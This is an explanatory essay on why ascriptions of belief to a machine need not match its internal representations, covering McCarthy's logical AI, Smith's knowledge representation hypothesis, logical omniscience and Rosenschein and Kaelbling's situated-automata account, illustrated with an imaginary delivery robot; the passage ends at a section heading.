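# Why a robot's logical language and its ascriptions of belief need not match the representations it actually uses

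## Three things to keep apart: the robot's language, our description and the machine's states

An ascription of belief is a statement that some system believes something, for example that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. People ascribe beliefs, goals and intentions to machines, and some machines produce such statements about themselves. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a machine must contain something like the sentence "the door is locked" to believe that the door is locked. John McCarthy, an American computer scientist who helped found artificial intelligence (AI) as a field, argued that it need not. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), his paper on the subject, treats belief as a rule that pairs a machine's states with sentences, whether or not the machine stores those sentences. But McCarthy also argued for decades that engineers should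 build machines that do store sentences and reason with them.

The two positions are consistent. Seeing why requires separating the notation, if any, in which a machine stores its sentences, the notation someone uses to describe the machine, and the physical or data-structure states that make the machine run.

### What a logical language is

A logical language is a formal notation with exact rules for forming sentences and drawing inferences. It has names for individual things, such as Door3, and predicates for properties and relations, such as Locked. Connectives join or modify sentences: ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". Quantifiers make general statements possible, and the commonest of them, ∀, means "for every". Here are two sentences that a robot in an office building might use:

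∀x (Locked(x) → ¬CanPass(x))

Locked(Door3)

In English, the robot cannot pass anything that is locked, and Door 3 is locked. One rule of inference allows a reasoner to replace the x of a "for every" sentence with any name, which gives Locked(Door3) → ¬CanPass(Door3). Another rule, modus ponens, leads from "if A then B" together with A to B. The conclusion is:

¬CanPass(Door3)

Both steps depend only on the form of the sentences. A program with no information about locks can carry them out, and it would reach the corresponding conclusion if a programmer replaced "Locked" with "G47" everywhere.

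In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of sentences also follows from every larger set that includes them. Everyday reasoning often breaks this condition. Someone who has concluded that the robot cannot get through Door 3 will take that back on hearing that it carries a key. Since the late 1970s, logicians and AI researchers have worked on nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can remove an old conclusion. McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, thought that machines would need such extensions to logic. He still started from logic because a computer that stores facts and reasons with them needs a precise language, and its program has to embody a precise idea of which new formulas it may derive from old ones.

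### Logical AI and its pure form

Logical AI is the research programme that puts a notation of this kind inside the machine. An agent represents its knowledge of the world, its goals and its present situation as sentences of logic, and decides what to do by inferring that an action is appropriate to its goals. McCarthy gave this definition in *Concepts of Logical AI* (2000), but the idea is much older. His *Programs with Common Sense* (1960) proposed a program, the advice taker, that would deduce both declarative and imperative sentences and take the corresponding action whenever it deduced an imperative one.

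The paper's worked example concerns a person who is sitting at a desk at home and has to get to the airport. Its premises include at(I,desk) and at(desk,home), and its intended conclusion is do(go(desk,car,walking)), an instruction to walk to the car. McCarthy had made "at" transitive, so that if A is at B and B is at C, then A is at C. In *Discussion of the Paper*, the printed record of the debate, the logician Bar-Hillel objected, among other things, that if "at" means "in the immediate neighbourhood of", this rule would soon imply that everything is next to everything else. Despite his expertise, Bar-Hillel had taken the symbol's meaning from its English spelling. McCarthy replied that he had never meant to capture the English word and had used "at" as a mnemonic for the transitive relation between a place and a part of that place.

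Bar-Hillel's other main objection was harder to answer. A machine with millions of stored facts must pick out the few that bear on its problem, and he doubted that any program could do this. McCarthy conceded that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he expected the conceptual difficulties to appear even in the small one. Thirty years later, McCarthy reported that programs relying on general logical deduction commonly drew many useless conclusions before reaching the one they needed. Disappointing results with such a program in 1969 had led researchers to turn to systems that used logic more sparingly, including the planner STRIPS.

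McCarthy still favored sentences because they do not depend on any one program. A person can supply a fact as a sentence without knowing how the receiving program works or whether it will use the fact, and the same fact can serve many purposes. The alternative was to alter a program's code or database directly, which McCarthy likened to "education by brain surgery".

McCarthy set out the strict form of the programme in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), a review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose. In what he called "pure logical AI", sentences of mathematical logic represent all of a program's knowledge and belief. One part of the robot's memory, which he named its consciousness, holds the sentences currently available for reasoning. New conclusions enter this part and push some older sentences out into the main memory. The robot performs a deliberate action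 because it has inferred that it should. McCarthy acknowledged that "Purity is inefficient", but chose the pure version to keep his discussion short.

Few working systems rely entirely on general logic. Many databases hold only sentences about named individuals, with no quantifiers, and hardware designers mostly use a logic without predicates. Other programs store logical sentences but draw conclusions with special-purpose routines. McCarthy attributed nearly all such restrictions to computational efficiency. His most extreme cases were machines that use no logical sentences, but he thought it was often still appropriate to ascribe beliefs and goals to them.

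### Internal language, ascription language, machine states

A machine's internal language is the notation, if it has one, in which it stores sentences and reasons with them. The ascription language is the language in which someone, possibly the machine itself, states what the machine believes or intends. The machine's states are the conditions of its hardware and data structures, such as voltages, register contents, lists, arrays and weights. A stored sentence is a machine state, since it is a pattern of bits, but many machine states are not sentences in any language.

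The central thesis is that a sentence in the ascription language implies nothing about the robot's internal language. If we say "the robot believes that Door 3 is locked", it does not follow that the robot stores Locked(Door3), or that it stores sentences of any kind. It might, but we would have to examine its internal states to find out.

McCarthy argues that a sentence ascribing a belief to a machine need not match any sentence inside it. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the ascriber chooses a language for convenience, and a person writing in English could systematically use French sentences to state what a machine believes. If each ascription implied a matching internal sentence, describing the same unaltered machine in French and in English would imply that it contained sentences in both languages. McCarthy draws the same conclusion from the thermostat. We can ascribe to it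 the belief that the room is too cold, but the subject and predicate of that sentence are part of our description, and the thermostat need have no concept of "too cold".

Chess programs show the gap between our description and the machine's states in a more capable machine. An onlooker may explain a move by saying that the program believes its opponent has an open file for his rooks. The programs McCarthy discussed in 2000 represented this at most by the value of a numerical coefficient in the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. That value is a single number, without the subject, verb and object of the belief the onlooker ascribes.

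A machine that stores sentences may still use a less expressive language than the person describing it. McCarthy's example from 1990 is a program for sterilising a container, written in Prolog, a programming language built on a restricted class of logical sentences. The programmer can enter the facts that a container is sterile if all the bacteria in it are dead, and that heating a can kills a bacterium in the can. The program then works through the bacteria one at a time, because it cannot draw the general conclusion that heating kills them all. A reasoner with full first-order logic, the standard logic of names, predicates and quantifiers, can prove the container sterile without a list of bacteria. An observer might say of either program, "It believes that everything in the container is dead," although only the first-order reasoner can form that general sentence.

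Ascriptions of belief can also follow the machine's states too closely. In *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, McCarthy (1990) declined to identify a robot's mental state with its machine state, because some features of the machine state are irrelevant to what the robot believes. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a traveller sets a motel alarm clock and wakes up on time without knowing whether a balance wheel, the mains frequency or a quartz crystal governs its rate. "Alarm clock" is a useful description because it leaves the mechanism open, and "believes that the door is locked" can be useful for the same reason.

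Kirsh (1991), in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, made a related distinction between the designer's conceptualisation of a task, the machine's conceptual system, and the way the machine encodes that system. McCarthy warned against inferring a stored sentence from a belief. Kirsh warned against the opposite inference, arguing that a structure in memory may share its name with an item in the designer's scheme without the machine having grasped the concept. For the machine to have the concept, the structure must play a part in a network of abilities that includes reasoning, perception and action.

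### A delivery robot with five stores

The example from here on is an imaginary robot that carries parcels around an office building and stores information in five places. The table gives one ascription for each place.

| Store | What it holds | A natural ascription | Is there a stored sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Locked(Door3), and the rule about locked doors | "It believes that Door 3 is locked." | Yes, Locked(Door3) |
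| Occupancy grid | For each small square of floor, the probability that something stands there | "It believes that something is in the way by the lift." | No |
| Battery register | The reading 11.2 volts | "It believes that its battery is low." | No |
| Subgoal stack | Tasks in order, with "reach the lift" on top | "It intends to get to the lift before it delivers the parcel." | No, though an entry may look like one |
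| Vision network | Trained weights, and the activity that a camera image sets off | "It believes that the object ahead is a person." | No |

The ascriptions are all in ordinary English, and their wording doesn't show which of them correspond to sentences in the database. The difference becomes clear when someone gives the robot a new sentence. If we tell it that card K opens every locked door on this floor and that Door 3 is on this floor, it can combine this with Locked(Door3) and infer that card K opens Door 3, a conclusion that no programmer prepared. If we then tell it that a robot with a low battery must not carry medicines, and the register is the only place where it holds information about its battery, it can't combine the new rule with anything and will go on carrying medicines. It may still drive to the charger at the right moment, because its control program compares the reading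 with 11.5 and starts the trip whenever the reading is smaller. When we call the battery "low", we are describing a state that the robot handles with just two numbers and a comparison.

The subgoal stack is the easiest store to misread. Its top entry might be the string reach(Lift), which has the form of a logical expression, but the control program only removes the entry and carries it out. No inference uses it as a premise, so it does not count here as a stored sentence. McCarthy (1997) argues in *Todd Moody's Zombies* that when a robot needs to form sentences about its own goals, a stack of subgoals does not suffice unless it is "observable and not merely obeyable".

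An engineer could try to make the robot pure by turning every store into sentences. This is easy for the battery, where a sentence such as Voltage(Battery,11.2) will do. The grid is harder, because a floor 20 metres square, divided into 10-centimetre squares, would need 40,000 sentences, one for each cell, and many would be out of date after each sweep of the sensors. For the vision network, it is not even clear what the sentences would be.

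### Smith's hypothesis that the internals do match

Many researchers expected our description of a machine to match its mechanism more closely, at least if the machine deserved to be called intelligent. Brian Cantwell Smith stated this expectation in the prologue to his MIT doctoral dissertation, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982). The claim is now known as the knowledge representation hypothesis, and *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis* (Rapaport 2004) reproduces two versions of it.

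The compact version sets two conditions on the structural ingredients of any mechanically embodied intelligent process. First, they must be structures that "we as external observers naturally take to represent a propositional account" of the knowledge the process exhibits. Second, whatever observers make of them, they must "play a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows this knowledge. "Formal" means that the machinery responds to the shape of the structures and not to their meaning, as in the inference about Door 3. The two conditions reflect Smith's insistence throughout the dissertation on analysing what symbols stand for independently of the behaviour they cause.

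Smith's hypothesis is compatible with McCarthy's thesis. McCarthy's thesis is that ascribing a belief to a machine does not by itself imply that the machine stores sentences. Smith's hypothesis is a general claim about how intelligent machines must work. Anyone who accepts it may argue from "this machine is intelligent and believes that p" to some internal structure that represents p, but the argument depends on the hypothesis as well as the ascription.

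Whether the delivery robot fits the hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is worded. The robot's database meets both conditions. An engineer reads Locked(Door3) as a statement about a door, and the robot turns back because the string is there. The battery register is a borderline case. It causes behaviour, and an engineer who sees 11.2 will naturally take it to mean that the battery is at 11.2 volts. If that counts as a propositional reading, almost any gauge qualifies and the hypothesis requires very little. The longer version is stricter. It requires structures "of a roughly linguistic sort", which a bare number hardly is, and those structures must represent whatever knowledge and beliefs the process may be said to possess. Under this version, the robot is a counterexample unless we stop ascribing to it a belief about the battery or deny that it reasons intelligently.

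Researchers disagreed about whether intelligent machines need such structures when Kirsh surveyed the field. He quoted the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who held that the most versatile machines would represent much of their knowledge declaratively, because a machine can use a declarative sentence for purposes its designer never foresaw. The robot showed this advantage with card K. The roboticist Rodney Brooks held instead that a system of carefully tuned and interconnected controllers could produce most intelligent behaviour without operating on concepts. Smith's hypothesis is false if Brooks was right about machines that reason.

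The most extreme alternative is a robot that reacts directly to its inputs, with neither memory nor inference. McCarthy argued in *Philosophical and Scientific Presuppositions of Logical AI* (1999) that such robots are inadequate for human-level intelligence, because the world contains too many important things that no one can observe directly. This is a good argument for keeping information about what is out of sight, but it does not show that the information must take the form of sentences. An occupancy grid also preserves the position of a trolley after the robot has turned the corner.

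## Belief as a stored sentence, as a derivable sentence and as correlation with the world

If the wording of an ascription does not show what a machine contains, we need another way to decide whether the ascription is true. Hadley (1989), in *The Many Uses of 'Belief' in AI*, distinguished six standards that AI researchers have used, and complained that the researchers were often unclear about whether they were explaining what belief is or building a practical tool. Some rejected a rival's definition as counter-intuitive, then defended their own, despite its odd consequences, as useful.

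Three definitions of machine belief differ most sharply. Under the first, a machine believes exactly the sentences it stores. Under the second, it also believes the sentences it can derive from them. Under the third, which is not among Hadley's six, it believes whatever must be true of the world whenever it is in its present internal state, regardless of which sentences it stores.

Door 3 is locked, and the delivery robot's database contains Locked(Door3) and the rule about locked doors. Which of the following does the robot believe?

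- Locked(Door3)
- ¬CanPass(Door3)
- Bolted(Door3), where Bolted means the same as Locked but appears nowhere in the robot's memory
- Locked(Door3) ∨ Raining, where ∨ means "or" and the weather has nothing to do with the door

### Believing only what is stored

Hadley calls the strictest definition the syntactic theory. A machine believes a sentence if and only if the sentence is in its belief base, a special region of its memory. The robot therefore believes Locked(Door3). It does not believe ¬CanPass(Door3) until it has made the two inferences and stored the result, and it believes neither of the remaining sentences.

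We still have to say what makes a region of memory a belief base, since the robot might also keep the string Locked(Door3) in a list of things to check or in a log of messages from other robots. Hadley suggests that a sentence belongs to the belief base if the agent is willing to act as though it were true or to use it as a premise in planning. The definition then depends partly on what the machine does with the sentence. It also requires that the agent can interpret the sentence, which most AI work did not address. Hadley's explanation was that the builders expected human users to supply the meaning.

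The usual complaint is that the syntactic theory divides beliefs too finely. Under this theory, someone can believe that Mary has a brother without believing that she has a male sibling, because the two sentences are different strings. Many people would say that this is one belief with several possible wordings, some of them unfamiliar to the believer. The same difficulty arises with machines. If one robot stores Locked(Door3) and another manufacturer's robot stores Bolted(Door3), both turn back at the door for the same reason, but under the syntactic theory they have no belief in common.

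But ordinary usage is sometimes just as fine-grained. Hadley imagines a child, Becky, who has heard a little about Mark Twain. She can believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Sam Clemens did, although both names refer to the same man. Logic teachers also meet students who accept "p or q" but not the logically equivalent "it is not the case that both p and q are false".

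Two of Hadley's other uses of "belief" are slightly coarser. On the intensional theory, a belief is a relation to a proposition, which different sentences can express. One could in principle translate two sentences into a standard logical form and check whether the results match. By this test, the two robots would share a belief if the translation treated Locked and Bolted as one predicate. But philosophers disagree about which sentences should match. G. E. Moore denied that everyone who believes that Mary has a brother also believes that she has a male sibling, although he could have accepted that "tadpoles swim" and "polliwogs swim" express the same belief.

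On the information view, a machine believes whatever it stores and whatever is logically equivalent to a stored sentence. Our robot therefore also believes that anything it can pass is not locked, which is the contrapositive of its rule about locked doors. It still does not believe ¬CanPass(Door3), because that sentence follows from the two stored sentences together but is not equivalent to either.

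### Believing whatever follows

On a broader definition, a machine believes a sentence if it stores the sentence or can derive it from stored sentences by the rules of some logic. By this definition, the robot believes ¬CanPass(Door3), as we would expect of a robot that turns back at the door. It does not believe Bolted(Door3), because nobody has given it a sentence connecting the two words.

If the logic is ordinary first-order logic, the robot also believes Locked(Door3) ∨ Raining, since "A" implies "A or B". Any other sentence could replace Raining, so the robot has infinitely many beliefs. It believes every theorem of that logic, including theorems too long to write down. If its database contains both Locked(Door3) and ¬Locked(Door3), it believes every sentence, because in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction.

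This consequence, that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, is known as logical omniscience. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka identified the problem in 1962, in a book that analysed knowledge and belief using possible worlds, or complete ways that things might be. In such an analysis, an agent believes p if p is true in every world compatible with its beliefs. When the premises of a valid argument are true in all those worlds, the conclusion is too, so the agent automatically believes it.

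Recent work treats logical omniscience as several problems. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) distinguishes several closure principles for belief, including closure under implication, logical equivalence and conjunction, and a logician can give up one while keeping the others. Logics that give up closure under equivalence can distinguish between two sentences that are true in exactly the same possible worlds, which brings back the dispute over how finely to divide beliefs.

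*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) offers the best-known repair. An agent's explicit beliefs are the ones it actually holds, and its implicit beliefs include everything that follows from them, so implicit belief remains omniscient. To weaken explicit belief, Levesque replaced possible worlds with situations, which may leave a sentence undecided or support both the sentence and its negation.

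A situation can support both Locked(Door3) and ¬Locked(Door3). In logic, Locked(Door3) → ¬CanPass(Door3) means "either Door 3 is not locked or the robot cannot pass it". The situation supports this conditional because it supports ¬Locked(Door3), but it need not support ¬CanPass(Door3). The robot can therefore hold both premises explicitly without holding the conclusion. But every situation that supports Locked(Door3) also supports Locked(Door3) ∨ Raining, so the robot automatically holds that useless belief, though it may lack the useful belief that it cannot pass the door.

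*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern 1985) offers three logics. One extends Levesque's to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. Another adds awareness: an agent explicitly believes a sentence if it implicitly believes the sentence and is aware of it. If the robot is aware of ¬CanPass(Door3) and not of the disjunction about rain, it has just the beliefs we wanted. But we chose which sentences the robot is aware of to get that result, so awareness needs some independent meaning. One suggestion is that an agent is aware of whatever it could derive within time T. In a logic that Song (2022) helped to develop, an agent's belief base determines what the agent is aware of.

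Fagin and Halpern's remaining logic treats an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs, and the clusters may contradict one another. A robot can then believe Locked(Door3) from its morning patrol and ¬Locked(Door3) from another robot's message without therefore believing every sentence.

Kurt Konolige restricted the deduction. In *A Deduction Model of Belief and Its Logics*, his 1984 Stanford thesis, an agent has a base of stored sentences and a set of inference rules, and it believes whatever the rules derive from the base. The rules may be too weak to reach every consequence, but an agent with a complete set is still omniscient. Suppose the robot can only substitute a name for x and apply modus ponens. It then believes ¬CanPass(Door3) but not the disjunction, because it has no rule for introducing "or". Of the three repairs, this one is the closest to a description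 of a real program, since a programmer can list a program's inference rules.

*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares the syntactic approach and awareness with two other repairs. One admits impossible worlds, in which a sentence and its negation may both be true. In the other, algorithmic knowledge, an agent knows a sentence if its question-answering procedure returns "yes" for that sentence. The paper also points out that researchers had largely ignored how to choose among these approaches in practice.

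Hadley argued that the logics of his day, Levesque's in particular, describe at best what an agent could justifiably come to believe, rather than what it does believe. Agents acquire beliefs over time, and sometimes they derive a conclusion and drop it because it conflicts with something else they believe. A logic that lists consequences represents neither process. In Levesque's logic, an agent also still has infinitely many beliefs, such as the disjunctions that follow from Locked(Door3). If these logics describe justifiable belief, it is no longer clear what is wrong with omniscience, because an agent is entitled to believe every consequence of what it believes.

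The objection matters in practice when a machine has to act before it has finished reasoning. Suppose the robot receives Locked(Door3) while driving towards the door, and needs two seconds to derive ¬CanPass(Door3) because it works through other sentences first. If we say that it already believes it cannot pass, we will expect it to brake two seconds too early. The time limit T helps only if we set it to match the robot's speed and know which inferences it will attempt first. Hadley notes that an agent might be able to derive a sentence within T but never do so, because it is pursuing another line of thought.

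Hadley's sixth use of "belief" replaces yes-or-no belief with a degree of confidence. He argued that a reasoner must at some point simply record a probability, and that we may treat this record as an entry of the form "P is x% likely" in its belief base. We can read the 0.8 in a cell of the delivery robot's occupancy grid as the sentence "there is an 80% chance that something stands here", but no part of the robot uses such a sentence as a premise. With this possible exception, all of Hadley's definitions begin with stored sentences.

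### Knowing by correlation

In the mid-1980s the computer scientists Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed a definition of knowledge that does not require a machine to store sentences. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, contrasted this situated-automata approach with the usual one, in which a machine knows a fact if its state encodes a sentence expressing the fact, or if its logic can derive such a sentence from others it encodes. The situated-automata approach instead defines knowledge by the relation between the machine's states and the states of its surroundings over time. The designer uses logic to analyse that relation.

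Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, gave the exact definition. Let x be some part of the machine that can take different values, and let s be a state of the world, machine included. In s, the part x carries the information that p if p is true in every possible world state in which x has the same value as in s. In symbols:

K(x,p) is true in s if and only if p is true in every possible s′ with x(s′) = x(s).

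Suppose a small device next to Door 3 has one bit of memory, wired to a sensor on the bolt. The bit is 1 when the door is locked and 0 when it is unlocked, and we can ignore the delay. The bolt can slide out only when the door is shut, so the door is either open, shut but unlocked, or shut and locked. The room behind the door has a light, which is not connected to the device. Since the light can be on or off in each case, the world has six possible states.

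| State | Bolt | Door | Light | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | locked | shut | on | 1 |
| s2 | locked | shut | off | 1 |
| s3 | unlocked | shut | on | 0 |
| s4 | unlocked | shut | off | 0 |
| s5 | unlocked | open | on | 0 |
| s6 | unlocked | open | off | 0 |

Suppose the actual state is s1. The bit is 1, and the only states with that value are s1 and s2. The door is locked and shut in both, so the device knows that it is locked and that it is shut, although it has no sensor for the door's position. The light is on in s1 and off in s2, so the device does not know whether the light is on. In s3, the bit is 0, which is compatible with four states. The device then knows that the door is unlocked but not whether it is shut.

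Bolted(Door3) is true in exactly the same states as Locked(Door3), so the device knows both or neither, and synonyms cause no problem. If it knows Locked(Door3), it also knows Locked(Door3) ∨ Raining, and it knows ¬CanPass(Door3) provided that no robot can get through a locked door in any possible state. Under the syntactic theory, by contrast, the device would have no beliefs.

The correlation test also applies to the robot's database. Suppose the robot wrote Locked(Door3) at nine o'clock, and nothing updates the entry when a caretaker unlocks the door. There is then a possible state in which the database contains the string but the door is unlocked. So the database does not carry the information that the door is locked, even at five past nine, when the door is still locked. The robot stores the sentence without knowing, in this sense, that it is true.

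Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition obeys a standard system of logic called S5. Write Kp for "the device knows that p". S5 contains the truths of ordinary propositional logic and four axioms about K:

- Distribution: if Kp and K(p → q), then Kq.
- Truth: if Kp, then p.
- Positive introspection: if Kp, then the device knows that Kp.
- Negative introspection: if not Kp, then the device knows that it does not know p.

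It also has a rule that the device knows everything provable in the system.

The table shows why the axioms hold. Distribution holds because if p and p → q are true in every state with the present bit value, so is q. The truth axiom holds because the actual state is one of those states. State s3 illustrates negative introspection. The device does not know there that the door is shut, because the bit is also 0 in s5, where the door is open. It lacks this knowledge in all four states with bit 0, so by the definition it knows that it does not know that the door is shut, even though it has no memory in which to store a sentence about its own ignorance. The axiom follows from the way the bit sorts the possible states into two groups.

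*The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) extended the analysis to machines with many parts by treating each part, down to single gates and delays, as an agent with knowledge of its own. Suppose we add a second bit, which is 1 when a contact in the frame shows that the door is shut. A bolt bit of 0 leaves s3 to s6 possible, and a contact bit of 1 leaves s1 to s4. Together, the two bits leave only s3 and s4, in which the door is unlocked and shut. A larger part of the machine therefore knows at least as much as each smaller part it contains. This allows engineers to design the parts separately and then combine them.

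### From a specification to a circuit

This definition was meant for building machines as well as analysing them. Rosenschein and Kaelbling liked the clear meaning of logical sentences but thought that a robot in a fast-changing environment often did not have time to draw inferences from them while it was moving. Their solution was to draw the inferences beforehand.

The first tool, Ruler, dealt with perception. A programmer wrote down in a Prolog-like notation what each input meant, what each internal location ought to mean, and some facts about how the environment behaves. The compiler worked backwards from the desired meanings, searching for proofs about what would be true initially and at the next tick of the clock. From those proofs it extracted expressions for computing the new values from the old ones, and it turned the expressions into a circuit that did not contain the programmer's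 sentences.

Kaelbling gave an example in 1991, which Michael Wooldridge's summary page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* (1994) quotes. The programmer specifies that it is raining whenever bit 1 is on, that the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. She asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. If we assume another input that is on when the sun is not out, this circuit will do:

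wet = rain OR (previous wet AND no sun)

The circuit needs two gates and a delay that holds the last output for one tick. A wire leading into the OR gate now encodes the fact that rain wets the ground. In Daniel Dennett's terms, the fact is now tacit, meaning it is built into how the circuit works. The output is on only when the ground is wet, but it can be off whether the ground is wet or dry.

The general construction has the same shape. Let M(v) be the set of situations in which a location has the value v, let S give the strongest statement that must hold one tick after some condition holds, and let R choose the value that best represents a statement. If the input is u and the present internal value is v, the next internal value is

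R(S(M(u) ∩ M(v))).

The designer combines what the input and memory together guarantee, works out what must be true a moment later, and stores the value that represents this. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's report includes a proof by induction that the internal value stays correlated with the world. The starting value is correct, and if the value is correct at one tick and the inputs are accurate, it is correct at the next. Stopping the compiler early still produces a correct circuit, but it may carry less information than it could have.

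A companion tool, Gapps, compiled goals into circuits that choose actions. In one example, a robot that can talk and push blocks has three priorities, in order: not to crash, to get a block into room 3 and not to bother people. Normally the robot pushes the block. If the block is in a corner and the robot cannot get behind it without hitting a wall, it asks a person to move the block out, then goes back to pushing. An onlooker would say that the robot would rather disturb someone than crash. But the compiler has already processed every sentence about goals, so the running robot only tests conditions and performs the action attached to the first one that is true.

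The theory also defines goals in terms of information. A part of the machine has the goal p if it carries the information that p implies N, a fixed top-level goal that Rosenschein and Kaelbling called "Nirvana". Suppose a hungry agent has a sandwich in the right-hand drawer and an apple in the left-hand one, and one of its registers loses the information about the apple. We can say that the register has forgotten one way to get food, or that it has committed itself to opening the right-hand drawer. Rosenschein and Kaelbling acknowledged that the definition awkwardly gives every machine the impossible as a permanent goal, since a contradiction implies anything, including N.

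No compiler can be sure of finding all the relevant proofs if the language for describing the environment is unrestricted, so Ruler used a restricted one. Rosenschein and Kaelbling ran it successfully on several small tracking problems, but left the compiling of circuits for visual recognition to future research. A compiled circuit cannot accept new sentences. If someone tells the delivery robot about card K, its database can add the new fact, but a circuit would generally need a new specification and another run of the compiler. Kaelbling (1993), in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, judged symbolic representations inefficient and hard to keep accurate in many cases, but preferable in others.

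### How knowledge depends on the rest of the system

Correlation depends on which states are possible, and that depends on the machine's surroundings as well as the machine. If a locksmith replaced the bolt on Door 3 with one that can slide out while the door is open, the bit would no longer carry the information that the door is shut, even though the device had not changed. A machine's behaviour can also matter. If the delivery robot's control program only ever stopped it in front of a shut door, a speed reading of zero would carry the information that there was a shut door ahead.

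In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) showed that such facts affect even the logic of knowledge. They stressed that this knowledge is "external", meaning that a system's designer uses the notion to reason about the system, but the system itself cannot use it to answer questions. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi investigated whether S5, whose axioms are all true of this knowledge, is also complete, meaning that it can prove everything that is always true of such knowledge.

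The main example concerns two robots, Alice and Bob. Let p be the statement that it is raining in San Francisco. Alice does not know whether p is true. However, she knows that if it is raining there, Bob has this information, and that if it is dry, Bob has not found that out. S5 permits this combination, but it can never arise under certain assumptions.

Suppose p is false. Then neither robot knows that it is false. If Bob honestly told Alice that he did not know p, she could rule out the case in which it is raining and he knows it, and would conclude that p is false. But if neither robot had the information when they finished observing the weather, they cannot discover it just by talking. So p must be true. This argument works in every state compatible with Alice's information, so Alice knows p, which contradicts the starting point.

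The state becomes possible if p is instead the statement that the communication line between Alice and Bob is working, because p then affects which messages can get through. Suppose Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it, so he knows that the line works. Alice does not know whether it works, but she knows that if it does, Bob knows it, and that if it is broken, he cannot tell, because for all he knows, she sent nothing.

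Three assumptions together produce the impossibility: the robots never forget, their initial states come from separate observations of the environment, and the environment has no influence on what happens afterwards. Under these assumptions S5 is incomplete and needs a further axiom that if the robots' pooled information rules out some state of the environment, then at least one robot's information already rules it out. Dropping any one of these assumptions makes S5 complete again. The first assumption is demanding because a machine that remembers everything generally needs unlimited memory. Fagin and colleagues' standard example of a machine that forgets is one with finitely many states.

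An engineer who says that a component knows something is also making a claim about the system around it, because two identical circuits can know different things if one has an unreliable cable.

### False beliefs and unwanted consequences

The truth axiom is an obvious difficulty for anyone who wants a definition of belief. Under this axiom, if the device knows that the door is locked, the door is locked. But people often have false beliefs, and we would like to say that a robot with a faulty sensor does too.

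If we add a state s7 to the table, in which the door is unlocked and open but the sensor has stuck and the bit is 1, then the value 1 is compatible with s1, s2 and s7. The device therefore never knows that the door is locked, even in s1, where everything works. It knows only that either the door is locked or the sensor is stuck. A single possible fault, however rare, removes the knowledge we wanted to ascribe. If the designer leaves s7 out of the table, the device regains that knowledge, but the definition does not apply when the sensor sticks.

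One answer is that Rosenschein and Kaelbling defined information, which ought to be true. This is reasonable for a designer who wants to prove that a machine will be right, but it does not help someone explain why the robot turned back from an open door.

Another answer adds a notion of belief separate from knowledge. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*, Friedman and Halpern keep knowledge that obeys S5 and treat belief as something an agent may have to give up. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* explains that an agent believes p if p is more plausible than not, given its internal state. Suppose we rank s1 and s2 as more plausible than s7. When the bit is 1, the device believes that the door is locked, and in s7 this belief is false. The device still believes everything it knows, and whenever it believes something, it knows that it does. But the wiring does not supply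 the ranking, so two engineers with different views about how often sensors stick could ascribe different beliefs to the same bit.

Probabilities might provide a less arbitrary ranking. Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, worked on a version in which an internal state makes a condition probable without guaranteeing it. But probabilities are harder to combine than guarantees. Suppose the door is locked 99 of every 100 times the bolt bit is 1. If the contact bit also indicates that the door is open, the door is almost certainly not locked. Because a condition can be very probable given the state of one part of the machine and very improbable given the states of two, engineers can no longer design the parts separately and simply combine the results. Rosenschein and Irani therefore had the designer set bounds on these probabilities that hold even when the states of other parts are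 taken into account.

The correlation definition also brings back omniscience. Distribution is one of its axioms, and any statement true in all possible states is true in all states with the bit at 1, so by this definition the one-bit device knows every theorem of mathematics. Friedman and Halpern's notion of belief does not avoid this, since it drops the truth axiom but keeps distribution.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling accept in their report that infinitely many formulas follow from a single stored value, but say this "causes no problem" because the machine need not represent them separately. Fagin and colleagues likewise regard distribution and negative introspection as controversial for human knowledge but not for the external kind. This defence works if we use the definition only to describe what a state guarantees about the world, but not if we also expect the machine to act on everything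 it knows.

Suppose that Door 3 has a keypad and a label showing the number 8,633, and that the code is always the smallest prime factor of the number on the label. A robot reads the label and stores 8,633 in a register. In every possible state in which the register has this value, the code is 89, because 8,633 is 89 times 97. By the definition, the register carries the information that the code is 89. But the motor that presses the keys needs 89 in a separate register, so the robot can't enter the code unless it can factor 8,633.

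The theory can describe this case because it ascribes knowledge to parts of a machine as well as to the whole. The register for the label carries the code, but the register for the motor does not. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's report treats moving information between such places as translating it from one representation into another. The computation required depends heavily on how each place represents the information. It takes very little when the two factors are small, but if the number has hundreds of digits and is the product of two large primes, the robot might carry the code in its memory indefinitely and never open the door.

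## McCarthy's definition: belief as a rule from states to sentences

McCarthy's 1979 definition concerns the whole set of beliefs that someone ascribes to a machine, and lists what makes one such set better than another. It avoids the results of two other definitions. Defining knowledge as correlation with the world implies that the robot knows the keypad code even if it can never use the number, and requiring a stored sentence for belief implies that a thermostat believes nothing.

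### Legitimate ascriptions and useful ones

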